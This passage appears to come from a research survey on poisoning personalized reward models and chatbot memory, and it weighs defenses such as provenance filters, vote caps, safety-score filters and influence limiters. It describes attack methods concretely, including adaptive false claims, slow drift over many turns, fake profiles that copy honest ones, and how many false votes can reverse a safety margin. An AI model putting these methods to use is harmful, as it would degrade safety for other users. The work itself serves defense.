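| Method | Successful poisoning | Genuine updates accepted | Ambiguous remarks wrongly stored |
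|---|---|---|---|
| Memory that favors recent statements | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Provenance filter, which accepts only the user's own messages | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| Simpler network trained on the same labels | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

CAPTURE was better than the provenance filter on all three measures. The simpler network did almost as well as CAPTURE, so most of the improvement seems to come from training on labeled examples of genuine and false changes.

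CAPTURE lost its security advantage over the provenance filter when the attacker adapted. This attacker had a copy of CAPTURE's trained weights, tried 32 wordings of each false claim and chose the one most likely to get into memory. Poisoning success rose to 24.7% against CAPTURE, compared with 22.1% against the filter, a difference that could be due to chance. Twelve outside testers who had not seen the system succeeded 18.3% of the time against CAPTURE and 26.3% against the filter.

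Text that the user pastes from elsewhere was the hardest case. The attacker puts a false claim in a document and the user copies it into the chat, so it arrives as the user's own message. These attacks succeeded 43.6% of the time against the provenance filter and 17.5% against CAPTURE, rising to 38.1% when the attacker adapted. For false claims in outside documents and tool results, attacks succeeded slightly less often against the filter (4.8%) than against CAPTURE (7.0%).

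CAPTURE is a synthetic benchmark that tests stored statements about a user's preferences, not a reward model fitted to votes. Votes contain much less information about a user's reasons than such statements do, so CAPTURE's percentages can't predict how often a crafted preference history would succeed. The personalized reward model closest to CAPTURE's setup is PLUS, which turns a history into a text summary.

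### Evidence that could tell them apart

Requiring proof of identity makes fake profiles harder to create, because one person can no longer open a hundred accounts. But a verified user can still lie about their own tastes when voting.

Truthful judgments can also be used to manipulate a model. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) used recorded judgments by 104 people on whether chatbot responses were safe. They kept every judgment truthful and every person's workload the same, but used past judgments to choose who would judge which response. This raised the share of new responses that the trained model flagged as unsafe from 15.6% to 72.4% in one version of the experiment, but only from 0% to 5% in another. The manipulator was the organization collecting the data. An outsider who can choose what particular users vote on might be able to do something similar, though with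 much less control.

Provenance, or where a piece of evidence came from, helps identify an attack when an outsider's text enters someone's history by an unusual route. It doesn't help when the victim or a fake profile casts the vote, because those votes arrive by the same route as everybody else's.

A longer history can help more. Hossain and colleagues matched 480 genuine changes with 480 false claims on similar topics at similar points in the conversation. Using only the time since the user last confirmed the old preference and the source of the new claim, they estimated δ at 0.335, so the two error rates must total at least 66.5%. The provenance filter came within rounding of this minimum, accepting 20.8% of false claims and rejecting 45.6% of genuine changes. These pairs were harder than the main benchmark, so the figures differ from those in the table. A classifier that read the whole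 history was correct 83.5% of the time. From this, they calculated that δ is at least 0.61 with the full history, which lowers the minimum total to 39% or less against this attacker.

However, an account with only a dozen comparisons has little history to examine, and a patient attacker can build up a longer one. Of the poisoning attempts that succeeded against CAPTURE, 21% repeated a small change over many turns. Hossain and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem.

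A direct question brings in new evidence. If false and genuine changes are equally common, Hossain and colleagues prove that always asking beats every rule that never asks when

cost of asking + error rate of the answers < (1 − δ) / 2.

The burden of interrupting the user is measured on a scale where one wrong decision counts as 1. With δ at 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.35. The answers in the benchmark were right 92% of the time, so asking would be worthwhile if an interruption were less than 0.27 times as bad as a wrong decision. CAPTURE asked in about 8% of turns. Without the questions, poisoning success rose by 5.0 percentage points and acceptance of genuine updates fell by 3.6 points.

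The proof assumes that the attacker can't change the answer. This is reasonable if an outsider has led the victim to cast misleading votes. The company could ask, "You seem to prefer medical answers without warnings. Is that right?", and the victim could say no. If the attacker owns the account or has its password, the attacker will say yes. An intruder might be caught if the question goes to the owner's phone or email, but a fake profile has no honest owner to ask.

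### Whether the disagreement is about taste or harm

The company may not need to identify attackers if it decides what to personalize by the type of preference. Gârbacea would personalize tone, length, format and technical level, since these mainly affect the user. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and anything that could harm other people would stay the same for everyone. Gârbacea would personalize politically or emotionally sensitive subjects only with safeguards. Under these rules, honest users and attackers could both get blunt answers if they asked for them, but neither could use their preferences to remove a warning about a dangerous drug combination. This works only if the company keeps the safety limits outside the user's profile.

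Attackers are hard to tell from honest users because people disagree about harm as well as taste. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied how annotators distinguish hateful posts from merely offensive ones. With three annotators per post, a two-to-one split could reflect a real difference in values or one person misreading the post. The reward model may also apply a harmless preference where it could cause harm, such as by extending a user's votes for blunt answers about cooking to questions about medicine.

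Jiang and colleagues suggest testing whether a proposed change alters the model's preferences on prompts where the safe behavior is known, and comparing the change with those from a small set of trusted participants. They say neither method solves the identifiability problem, but both would make attacks harder. The first method seems better suited to personalization, because it measures harm directly and doesn't penalize people just for differing from the trusted group.

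### Inverting the votes of accounts that disagree

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, go further than filtering and try to learn from dishonest votes. Their method, TriTrust, gives each annotator k a trust value t(k) and learns it together with a shared reward:

P(k prefers a to b) = sigmoid(t(k) × (r(a) − r(b))).

A positive t(k) means the annotator tends to choose the answer with the higher reward. When t(k) is near zero, the annotator's votes have almost no influence. A negative t(k) reverses the votes, so a vote for the harmful answer counts as evidence for the safe one. If the safety margin is 1.5 and t(k) is −1, the predicted probability that the annotator chooses the safe answer is only 18%.

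Reversing every reward and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the votes can't show which side is right. TriTrust assumes that reliable annotators outnumber those who consistently oppose the true reward. It learned the correct reward in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable annotators and one opposed, but in none of the runs with one reliable and three opposed. In tests with ten annotators, it succeeded about 99% of the time when the reliable ones outnumbered the opposed ones.

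Hosseini and colleagues tested TriTrust on control tasks with simulated annotators, not on language models. In a simulated robot task where one of four annotators opposed the true reward, TriTrust reached a success rate of about 85%, while a standard method that trusted everyone equally stayed near zero. Annotators who opposed the true reward only a quarter or half of the time got trust values near zero or slightly above. An attacker who votes honestly on most questions and lies only about dangerous ones might therefore keep a positive trust value.

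Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenter's votes could override valid minority preferences. Suppose most people like gentle answers and one person consistently prefers blunt ones. TriTrust could count that person's votes as support for gentle answers, which is worse for them than having their votes ignored. The method assumes that everyone is trying to report the same underlying preference, but personalization is meant for people whose preferences differ. TriTrust might still be useful for comparisons about a safety rule that applies to everyone.

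### Strict or tolerant filtering

Strict filtering makes the most sense for the parts of a model that all users share, where fake profiles can affect strangers. Leaving an honest user's votes out of shared training harms that user less than ignoring the votes entirely, because the model can still use them to fit the user's own weights. An attacker who fails can easily open a new account and try again.

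The case for tolerating suspicious preference histories is that the honest users a detector wrongly flags are mostly those with unusual tastes. Suppose 990 of a company's 9,900 genuine users have unusual tastes, and its detector wrongly flags 32% of them but only 2% of everyone else. The overall false positive rate is only 5%, but almost a third of the minority is excluded. If the shared scoring functions no longer capture the minority's tastes, fitting weights for each user can't recover them. Meanwhile, a careful attacker may adapt and evade the detector.

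The right threshold depends on the cost of each error. If p is the probability that a flagged account is fake, removing it is worthwhile when

p × harm from keeping a fake account > (1 − p) × harm from removing a genuine one.

In the earlier example, a detector flagged 90 fake accounts and 495 genuine ones. Removing them all would be worthwhile only if keeping a fake account did at least 5.5 times as much harm as removing a genuine one. That could be true if the fake accounts' votes train everyone's model to prefer dangerous medical advice, but it is hard to believe if they only vote for shorter answers. This is a reason to remove accounts more readily for unusual votes on dangerous subjects than for equally unusual votes on style.

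### An appeal for flagged users

Gârbacea argues that users should be able to see, correct, contest and reset the preferences a system has learned about them. This could be the basis of an appeal procedure for flagged accounts. The company would first keep the account's votes out of shared training without deleting them, and let the user keep an adjustable style profile. It would tell the user in general terms what it had done and why, because a precise explanation would help attackers adjust their votes.

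The reviewer should look for evidence that doesn't depend on the user's opinions, such as whether one person controls many accounts or whether a login came from a new device. The user could confirm or withdraw particular votes, which would help if an intruder had cast some of them, but shouldn't have to justify a preference such as liking blunt answers. If the reviewer finds no independent sign of manipulation, the company would restore the votes and use them in the next round of training.

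At ten minutes each, reviewing all 585 flagged accounts in the example would take about 98 hours. Attackers can appeal too, so a confident reply shouldn't be enough to clear an account. The company could learn from successful appeals which groups its detector flags unfairly, but many honest users will never appeal, so to estimate the detector's real error rate it would also need to review a random sample of the flagged accounts whose owners didn't appeal.

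## Limiting how far a history can move that user's own reward

No detector catches every crafted history, so a company also needs to limit how much a history can change the safety margin. If the limit applies to every user, the company doesn't have to work out who is lying. The limit would be useful even without attacks, because ordinary personalization can make a model less safe.

### Safety losses and gains without an attacker

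Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods of learning preferences on three data sets. They tested safety only for the simplest personalized method, which trains a separate reward model for each user. They took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning and trained it further on one person's preferences. Its RewardBench scores for safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%.

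The loss depended on how much users disagreed. Scores hardly changed on a set of Reddit summaries, where each of the five annotators sided with the majority 81% to 87% of the time. They fell on PersonalLLM and on P-SOUPS, a data set whose simulated users have opposite tastes in expertise, level of detail and style. None of those tastes concerns safety, so the loss was probably a side effect of retraining the network, as when politeness training removed 92% of the safety margin in Puri and Prakash's experiment. Designs that freeze the network and fit a few weights might lose less, but Dong and colleagues didn't run the safety test on them.

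Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, found that chatbots with memory can give harmful answers more often even when the memories are truthful and harmless. Their benchmark, PS-Bench, sends a chatbot the same harmful requests with and without three such memories from the user's everyday conversations. Guo and colleagues tested five memory systems with each of five language models, and the average share of harmful answers rose in all 25 combinations. The smallest relative increase was 15.8% (from 23.1% to 26.8% of answers) and the largest was 243.7% (from 9.0% to 30.9%). In one example, memories of hiking led the chatbot to treat a dangerous request as a question about campfires.

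The subject of the memories mattered more than their number. When Guo and colleagues added conversations on a single theme, such as loneliness or money trouble, harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme. A history can therefore be dangerous without containing harmful content, and a filter for such content would not detect it.

In *CASTLE*, Jia, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that personal information raised the safety scores of chatbot answers. They wrote 92,908 scenarios in which a student asks a chatbot a question, and tested 18 language models. Without information about the student, no model averaged more than 2.42 out of 5 for safety. With a profile of the student's age, personality, mood and recent results, scores rose from between 1.8 and 2.5 to above 3 in several areas of risk. For example, a sympathetic reply that comforts most students might encourage a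 student who is close to dropping out to do so. However, the safety score includes how well an answer fits the student's profile, so models that couldn't see the profile were bound to do worse. The score also doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests.

These results are compatible because the studies changed different things. Dong and colleagues changed the network itself, while PS-Bench and CASTLE changed only what the model read. PS-Bench paired a harmful request with a history that supplied an innocent explanation, and CASTLE paired a harmless-looking question with a profile that revealed a danger.

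One possible response is an asymmetric limit, which lets a history make the model more careful but restricts how much less careful the history can make it. Guo and colleagues tested something similar. Their chatbot looked for memories that might excuse a request, then added a reminder not to use them that way. This cut harmful answers by about 27% on average across three memory systems. With two of the systems, the chatbot remembered its users about as well as before. With the third, its scores on two measures of a memory test fell by 19% and 37%.

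### Non-negative weights keep the margin within a range

For a personalized reward model, the formula for the reward can show exactly how far a history can go. Take one prompt with a safe and a harmful answer, and let m(k) be the safety margin according to basis reward k alone. In LoRe, the design of Bose and colleagues, the user's margin is

margin(u) = Σ w(u, k) × m(k), with every w(u, k) ≥ 0 and Σ w(u, k) = 1.

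A user's margin is a weighted average of the basis rewards' margins m(k), so it can't be lower than the smallest m(k) or higher than the largest. If two basis rewards have margins of 2 and 0.5, every user's margin lies between 0.5 and 2, and no history can make the model score the harmful answer higher.

Suppose the margins are 2 and −0.5 instead. If w is the weight on the second basis reward, the user's margin is

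2 × (1 − w) − 0.5 × w = 2 − 2.5 × w,

which becomes negative once w passes 0.8.

This protection disappears if the weights can be negative, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' PReF. For example, weights of −1 and 1 turn margins of 2 and 0.5 into a user margin of −1.5.

The range limits how far a history can move the margin, but not how quickly. LoRe's fitting formula has no penalty for extreme weights. If a new user casts one vote, and the second basis reward favors the chosen answer more strongly than the first, the best fit puts all the weight on the second. If the two basis rewards give margins of 2 and −0.5, a single false vote could reverse the ranking.

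Honest votes make this harder. Suppose a victim has cast ten honest votes, each for an answer that scores one point higher than the alternative under the first basis reward and the same under the second. An intruder adds votes on pairs where the answers differ by one point under the second basis reward and score the same under the first. The intruder would need 15 false votes to push w past 0.8.

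### Capping the number of votes

With coefficients of either sign, the limit has to come from the penalty, which in PReF is (β/2) times the squared length of λ, the list of the user's coefficients. For each vote, let d be the list of differences between the chosen and rejected answers' scores on the shared functions. At the best fit, the pull of the penalty balances the pull of the votes:

β × λ = Σ P(opposite vote) × d.

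P(opposite vote) is the probability that the fitted model gives to the choice the user didn't make. It is always less than 1. If there are n votes and no d is longer than D, then

length of λ ≤ n × D / β.

Capping the number of comparisons therefore caps the coefficients, whatever the votes are. This limit is generous, because the probability of the opposite vote shrinks as the model learns to expect the user's choices. Multiplying both sides of the balance by λ gives a closer limit:

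β × (length of λ)² = Σ P(opposite vote) × (fitted difference in rewards) ≤ 0.278 × n.

One vote can contribute at most 0.278, as in the formula of Nika and colleagues. The table compares the two limits when β and D are both 1. Its last column shows the result of n identical votes on pairs that differ by one point on a single shared function.

| Votes | Limit n × D / β | Limit √(0.278 × n / β) | Result of identical votes |
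|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.67 | 1.63 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.36 | 2.13 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.28 | 3.36 |

Even with a cap on votes, a history may still be able to move the user's reward too far. The absolute value of the user's safety margin is at most the length of λ times the length of the vector of the shared functions' margins. For margins of 2 and 0.5, the second length is √(2² + 0.5²), or about 2.06. Ten well-chosen votes could then produce a safety margin as low as −3.4.

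A company that caps the number of votes must decide which ones to keep. Suppose an account's owner has cast 200 honest votes, an intruder adds 20 false ones, and the cap is 20. If the system keeps the most recent votes, every vote it keeps is false. If it samples 20 at random from all 220, only about two will be false, but the model will adapt slowly when the owner's tastes change.

### Pulling users toward the average

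PReF's penalty pulls a user's coefficients toward zero, where the safety margin is also zero and the reward model scores the safe and harmful answers equally. Pulling them toward the average user's coefficients would be safer, provided the average user has a good safety margin. The limit n × D / β would then apply to the distance from the average.

Suppose the average user's margin is 1.5, the shared functions' margins are again 2 and 0.5, D is 1 and β is 20. With n votes, the margin can fall by at most n × 2.06 / 20. Fourteen votes can lower it by at most 1.44, so they can't reverse the ranking. With 15 votes, the limit exceeds 1.5 and no longer rules out a reversal. The closer limit from the table doesn't apply, because an attacker can choose votes that the average user would be very unlikely to cast.

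The penalty also limits how far the reward can adapt to honest users with unusual tastes. One simulated user in Dong and colleagues' version of PersonalLLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A model that started this user near the average would need many votes to learn their tastes, and a strict cap might keep it from ever learning them.

When a user has cast few votes, though, shared starting weights can improve predictions. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues predicted 64.9% of new users' choices correctly with MRM's shared starting weights, compared with 63.1% when they learned each user's weights separately. Accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new users also rose, from 36.1% to 37.9%, which is still worse than guessing.

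Designs that use an encoder or a text summary don't have weights that a company can limit this way. The company could instead cap the difference between a user's final reward for any answer and the average user's at some amount c. The safety margin could then fall by at most 2 × c. If the margin is 1.5 for the average user and c is 0.5, it would stay at 0.5 or above. The company would first have to put the two rewards on the same scale, because adding a constant to all of a user's rewards changes none of their preferences but could push every score to the limit. With the cap, the model also couldn't tell a strong taste from a very strong one.

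### Auditing each basis reward

LoRe makes each user's reward a weighted average of basis rewards, so if every basis reward ranks a safe answer above a harmful one, every possible user's reward does too. Testers can therefore audit safety by checking a handful of functions instead of thousands of users. MRM uses only two basis rewards in its main experiments, though its weights don't have LoRe's restrictions.

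Suppose each of two basis rewards ranks all 3,000 test pairs correctly. By the earlier rule of thumb, each one's true reversal rate is probably below 0.1%. A mixture can rank a pair wrongly only if at least one basis reward does, so any user's reversal rate on similar pairs is probably below about 0.2%. The audit can't rule out failures on prompts unlike those in the test, and the company would have to repeat it whenever it retrained the basis rewards.

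If a basis reward fails, the company can retrain it, remove it or cap its weight. In the example with margins of 2 and −0.5, capping the second weight at 0.6 keeps the user's margin at 0.5 or higher. But the basis reward that fails may represent a harmless taste, such as a liking for blunt answers. Restricting it would make the model worse for people with that taste.

An audit of this kind doesn't help if the coefficients can be negative, because a negative coefficient turns a function that ranks every safe answer first into one that ranks every harmful answer first.

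### Adding a safety score or filtering the answers

A company can also add a safety score that no preference history can change. The total reward is then the personalized reward plus some multiple of the safety score. A large enough personalized reward can still outweigh the safety score.

Suppose the system has three answers to choose from, and a crafted history has given the dangerous one the highest personalized reward. The table shows which answer the system chooses under each of three rules.

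| Answer | Personalized reward | Safety score | Reward + 0.5 × safety | Reward × safety | Passes a filter at 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Borderline | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.30 | No |
| Dangerous | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | No |

If the system adds the safety score to the personalized reward, it returns the dangerous answer. Multiplying the safety score by anything above 0.8 before adding it would fix this case, but if another history raised the dangerous answer's reward to 2, the multiplier would have to exceed 1.8. The company can choose a multiplier that is large enough for every history, but only if it has already limited how far a history can move the personalized reward.

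Multiplying the two scores is safer than adding them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an OpenAI training method that does this. Each response to a safety-related prompt is scored from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A completely unsafe response gets a reward of 0 however helpful it is, while a safe alternative can still get a high one. In the table, multiplication rules out the dangerous answer but returns the borderline one.

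The method was not designed for personalized rewards, which can be negative. A safe answer with a personalized reward of −1 would have a product of −1 and rank below a dangerous answer with a product of zero. The company would need to rescale the rewards first.

A hard constraint removes unsafe answers before the personalized model ranks the rest. In the table, only the cautious answer remains, and no preference history can bring back the others. In the earlier best-of-64 example, a manipulated reward model selected a harmful answer about 47% of the time. A filter that removed 95% of harmful answers would reduce this to about 3%.

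The guarantee depends on how accurate the filter is. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) uses the term "safety hacking" for cases in which the selected answer passes a learned filter but is unsafe. The 3% figure depends on the filter making its mistakes at random. If some kinds of harmful answer regularly pass, a crafted history that favors those kinds would make the system select them more often. A strict filter also blocks some safe answers, and if no answer passes, the system has to refuse.

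The filter's threshold shouldn't be learned from the same votes the filter is meant to limit. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) analyzes users who agree on how dangerous each action is but tolerate different amounts of danger, so the only limit they all share is the most permissive user's. If a company used this consensus as its filter, one false history with a very high tolerance for danger could loosen the limit.

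### Exceptions for verified professionals

A fixed filter will sometimes refuse people with good reasons to ask, such as a vaccine researcher who may need details about a virus that a chatbot shouldn't give to everyone. But a preference history is poor evidence of someone's profession, since anyone can vote as a researcher would.

In *PALETTE*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) propose that the provider check a user's credentials and then relax refusals only in the authorized subject. The provider keeps control of the modified model, and the user can only send it requests. Tan and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with expert questions about chemical, biological and computer security, and with general harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests the model refused.

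| Authorized subject | Chemistry | Biology | Cybersecurity | General harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 93.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Chemistry | 7.2% | 75.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Biology | 87.7% | 10.1% | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 93.5% | 85.4% | 2.9% | 85.2% |

The model mostly kept refusing in the other subjects. But after authorization for chemistry, it failed to refuse about a quarter of the biology questions, up from 7%. After authorization for cybersecurity, it failed to refuse about 15% of general harmful requests, up from under 1%. A provider would therefore need to test every subject after each authorization, or keep a separate filter for the most dangerous subjects.

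Tan and colleagues assume that the credential check works and describe authorization as an open problem. A stolen professional account would give an intruder much more than a crafted history could. Still, the provider can revoke a credential at once, while false votes may influence the reward until someone finds and deletes them.

### Who should decide the limits

For all these methods, somebody has to decide which preferences a user may change. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, propose limiting personalization at several levels. National or international rules come first, companies can add their own, and users personalize the model within both.

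OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has a similar structure. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) distinguishes three kinds of rule. Neither users nor developers can override the hard rules, which mostly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm and breaking the law. The model can adjust some defaults, such as tone, without being asked. It can change others, such as truthfulness and objectivity, only if someone explicitly tells it to.

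A preference history is not an explicit instruction. If a company applied the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec to a personalized reward model, votes could make answers blunter or shorter, but not less truthful, and could not push them past a hard safety limit. An outsider who tampered with someone's history could then do much less damage. However, the Model Spec describes intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet follow it fully.

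OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, organizing it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). A new subsection covers how the model should use memories and other context to judge what people prefer (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the three kinds of rule probably still apply in some form.

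The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also combines a short list of absolute prohibitions with many defaults that businesses and users can adjust.

One objection is that such limits impose a few companies' values on everyone. Dong and colleagues raise this concern about current alignment, in which a fairly small group of researchers and organizations chooses the targets. They present personalization as a way to share that power, but warn that it can also reinforce biases and political polarization. OpenAI partly accepts the objection. It doesn't want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", and says it only adds rules that could restrict intellectual freedom when it considers them necessary.

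The objection is weak against a ban on help with chemical weapons, because the ban protects people who never agreed to the user's preferences. It is much stronger against limits on political opinions, religious subjects or risks that adults take with their own health. But allowing personalization on those subjects also exposes them to manipulation. Requiring an explicit instruction is a reasonable compromise, because users can still choose a different standpoint but the system doesn't infer one from their votes. This doesn't help if an intruder can give the instruction, so the account's owner should also be able to see such a change and easily reverse it.

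Some people want stricter limits than the company's. One of Tan and colleagues' test profiles is an Arab publisher that considers pork and alcohol unsuitable subjects. Of the requests this publisher would disallow, the original Llama-2-7B model handled 34.5% as the publisher wanted. After adaptation, the model handled 86.2% of them that way and still answered every request the publisher allowed. The company could let users add such restrictions without credentials, because a false history that added them would make the chatbot less useful but would rarely make it dangerous.

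## Limiting how far a group of accounts can move other users' rewards

Capping a user's own weights doesn't help much if fake profiles have already changed the basis rewards that those weights combine. To protect other users, a company has to limit how much a group of accounts can influence the shared parts of the model during training. After deleting the fake profiles it detects, it can make accounts more expensive, restrict how much each one counts, and combine their votes in a way that limits the effect of extreme ones. It can then calculate how much damage the remaining fake profiles might still do.

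### Making accounts expensive

A 1% attack on 5,000 training users takes 50 accounts, which would cost $5 at ten cents each. If every account needed a $20 subscription, those 50 would cost $1,000, and the 2,000 accounts needed to surround a typical newcomer in CoPL's survey would cost $40,000.

Van Roy and Yan (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, consider asking each user for a credit card number. They think this could work in some cases, but on a service that doesn't take payments it would intrude on users' privacy and drive them away. It would also shut out people without a card and people with good reasons to stay anonymous, some of whom probably hold unusual views.

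A milder rule would train the shared basis rewards only on verified accounts but still personalize answers for everyone, so new users could get their own weights immediately. The basis rewards would then reflect the tastes of people willing to verify themselves, which may differ from other users' tastes.

Verification doesn't stop an attacker from paying real people to vote. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) mentions a side market where people could buy high ratings from some users of Digg, a site that recommended articles. Making accounts hard or expensive to create still supports nearly every other defense, because the others assume that fake accounts are limited in number or in their share of the data.

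### Letting influence grow with accuracy

In LoRe, a fake profile counts as much as a genuine user as soon as it enters the training set. Resnick and Sami's Influence Limiter (2007) starts a new account with almost no influence and lets it earn more.

The system tracks how each new rating changes its prediction for a target user, such as Alice. If Alice later rates the item, the system can check whether the change made the prediction better or worse. Each account has an allowance equal to the improvement it has produced so far plus a small starting amount, c/n. The system shrinks the effect of the account's next rating so that the possible harm never exceeds the allowance. Each account can therefore do at most c/n of net harm, and n fake accounts together can do at most c.

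Suppose c is 1 and n is 100, so each account starts with an allowance of 0.01. The prediction is the probability that Alice will like an item, and the error is the squared difference between this and the outcome (1 if she likes it, 0 if she doesn't). The prediction starts at 0.5, and a new account's rating would raise it to 0.9. If Alice disliked the item, this would increase the error from 0.25 to 0.81, far more than the allowance. The system therefore moves the prediction only to 0.51. If Alice likes the item, the error falls by about 0.01, and the account's allowance nearly doubles.

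The table follows an account that is right every time, with each prediction starting at 0.5.

| Accurate ratings so far | Allowance | Highest prediction the next rating can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.90, with no reduction |

To withstand 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100, the starting allowance would have to be a hundred times smaller. Because the allowance roughly doubles with each accurate rating, an honest account would then need 14 accurate ratings instead of seven to reach full influence.

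During this wait, the system discards useful information from honest raters. Resnick and Sami proved that the loss per honest rater is at most proportional to log(n/c). In 2008 they also proved that any equally robust recommender must lose about this much in the worst case, because it takes many ratings to tell a well-informed person from someone guessing at random. The loss grows with the number of fake accounts, so no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of them.

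This is a considerable drawback for personalized reward models, whose users may supply only 10 to 20 comparisons. In the example, an honest newcomer would need between a third and all of those comparisons to gain full influence over other users' rewards, though the newcomer's own weights could be updated without that delay.

An attacker can also vote honestly for a while and then use the accumulated allowance to do harm. This is tolerable with films, since the earlier votes helped people, but good votes about recipes don't make up for dangerous medical advice. A company could keep a separate allowance for each subject, though honest users would then have to earn their influence in each one. The guarantee also covers only the immediate change in a prediction. Resnick and Sami left open how to stop an attacker whose ratings distort later predictions.

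### What counts as accuracy when tastes differ

The Influence Limiter doesn't require preferences to have a correct answer, because it tests other people's ratings against a user's own later ratings. A company could similarly train a reward model with and without a batch of accounts, then test whether including the batch helps the model predict other users' later votes.

The result would depend on whose votes the company used for the test. If it used the average user's votes, someone whose unusual tastes helped predict the votes of fifty similar people might never earn any influence. Measuring accuracy separately for each group of similar users would be fairer. The test votes also have to come from accounts the attacker doesn't control, or fake profiles could earn influence by predicting one another's votes. A panel of verified users would help, provided it included people with unusual tastes.

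For dangerous subjects, the company could use the test that Jiang and colleagues suggest, on prompts with a known safe answer, and give less influence to any batch that lowers the safety margin on those prompts. Nobody seems to have tried this on a personalized reward model.

In principle, protection against manipulation doesn't have to favor the majority. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) describes a protocol for users who repeatedly decide whether to interact with one another. Its guarantee holds simultaneously for every group of honest users, even if the groups have incompatible tastes. Each user's worst-case loss doesn't depend on the number of users and grows more slowly than the number of interactions. Deciding whether to interact is much simpler than learning a reward for new text, so it is unclear how much of the guarantee would carry over.

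### Why neighbors are easier to distort than mixtures

Limits on individual accounts work better if the learning method itself is hard to distort. Van Roy and Yan compare nearest-neighbor recommenders with a class of methods they call linear. If a share r of the profiles is fake, a linear method gives any list of ratings the probability

P(list) = (1 − r) × P(list, from honest data) + r × P(list, from fake data).

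As Alice rates more items, the method learns which of the two sources describes her better. Suppose 10% of the data is fake, the honest source gives each of her ratings a probability of 80%, and the fake source gives it 50%. The fake source's weight falls from 10% to about 1% after five ratings, and to 0.1% after ten.

Van Roy and Yan prove that, averaged over a user's first n ratings,

distortion ≤ (1/n) × ln(1 / (1 − r)).

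Distortion is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, between the predictions made with and without the fake data. The combined method gives every list of ratings at least 1 − r times the probability it would have without the fake data. This puts a fixed limit on the total distortion, so the limit on the average distortion per rating falls as the number of ratings grows. If a system predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time and 10% of its data is fake, its accuracy stays at 75% or above once new users have rated 21 items. The bound holds even if the attackers coordinate and know all the honest data.

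Nearest-neighbor methods have no such protection. In Van Roy and Yan's counterexample, half the profiles are fake. Each one copies an honest profile and adds wrong ratings for the items that person skipped. Of the two, only the fake copy has ratings that the method can use to predict the skipped items. For every second item, the method predicts 2/3 when the right answer is 1, and this error never shrinks as the user rates more items. CoPL's neighbor weighting might have a similar weakness, since a good fake copy can stay close to a new user no matter how many votes that user casts.

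Van Roy and Yan also tested three methods on Netflix ratings from 4,000 honest users, adding 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fake profiles that promoted half of the 500 films. For users with long histories, the linear method and a similar one had much less distortion than the nearest-neighbor method, and their distortion always stayed below the bound. Without an attack, these two methods were also more accurate than the nearest-neighbor method for those users.

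However, the bound limits only the average distortion, so a minority of users can still be seriously harmed. Suppose 1% of honest users vote as Alice does on ordinary questions, and an attacker adds fake profiles that vote the same way and make up 1% of the data. Half of the profiles that match Alice are now fake. If the honest users who match her choose a certain harmful answer 18% of the time and the fake profiles always choose it, her predicted chance of preferring it rises from 18% to 59%. If her votes instead matched those of half the honest users, an attack of the same size would raise it only to about 20%.

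LoRe isn't linear in this sense, because it fits all users' data together. A company could get a similar guarantee by training one model on verified accounts and another on the rest, then mixing their predicted probabilities. If the unverified model had a starting weight of 10%, the bound would apply with r at 10% however many fake accounts were in that model's training data, as long as none were verified. This would disadvantage people with rare tastes whose like-minded users were mostly unverified, since the system would need more votes before it gave much weight to the model that suited them.

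### Means, medians and honest minorities

Robust aggregation combines many accounts' data so that a few extreme values have little effect. Suppose a company sets newcomers' starting weight on a shared caution score using the weights of nine honest users, which are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. The table shows what happens when an attacker adds extreme values.

| Accounts | Mean | Median |
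|---|---|---|
| Nine honest | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nine honest, two fake at −10 | −1.0 | 0.9 |
| Nine honest, two fake at −1,000 | −181 | 0.9 |
| Nine honest, eight fake at −10 | −4.2 | 0.6 |
| Nine honest, nine fake at −10 | −4.5 | −4.7 |

Two fake accounts reverse the sign of the mean, but they barely move the median, no matter how extreme their values are. Fake accounts can't push the median below the lowest honest value unless they make up at least half of all accounts.

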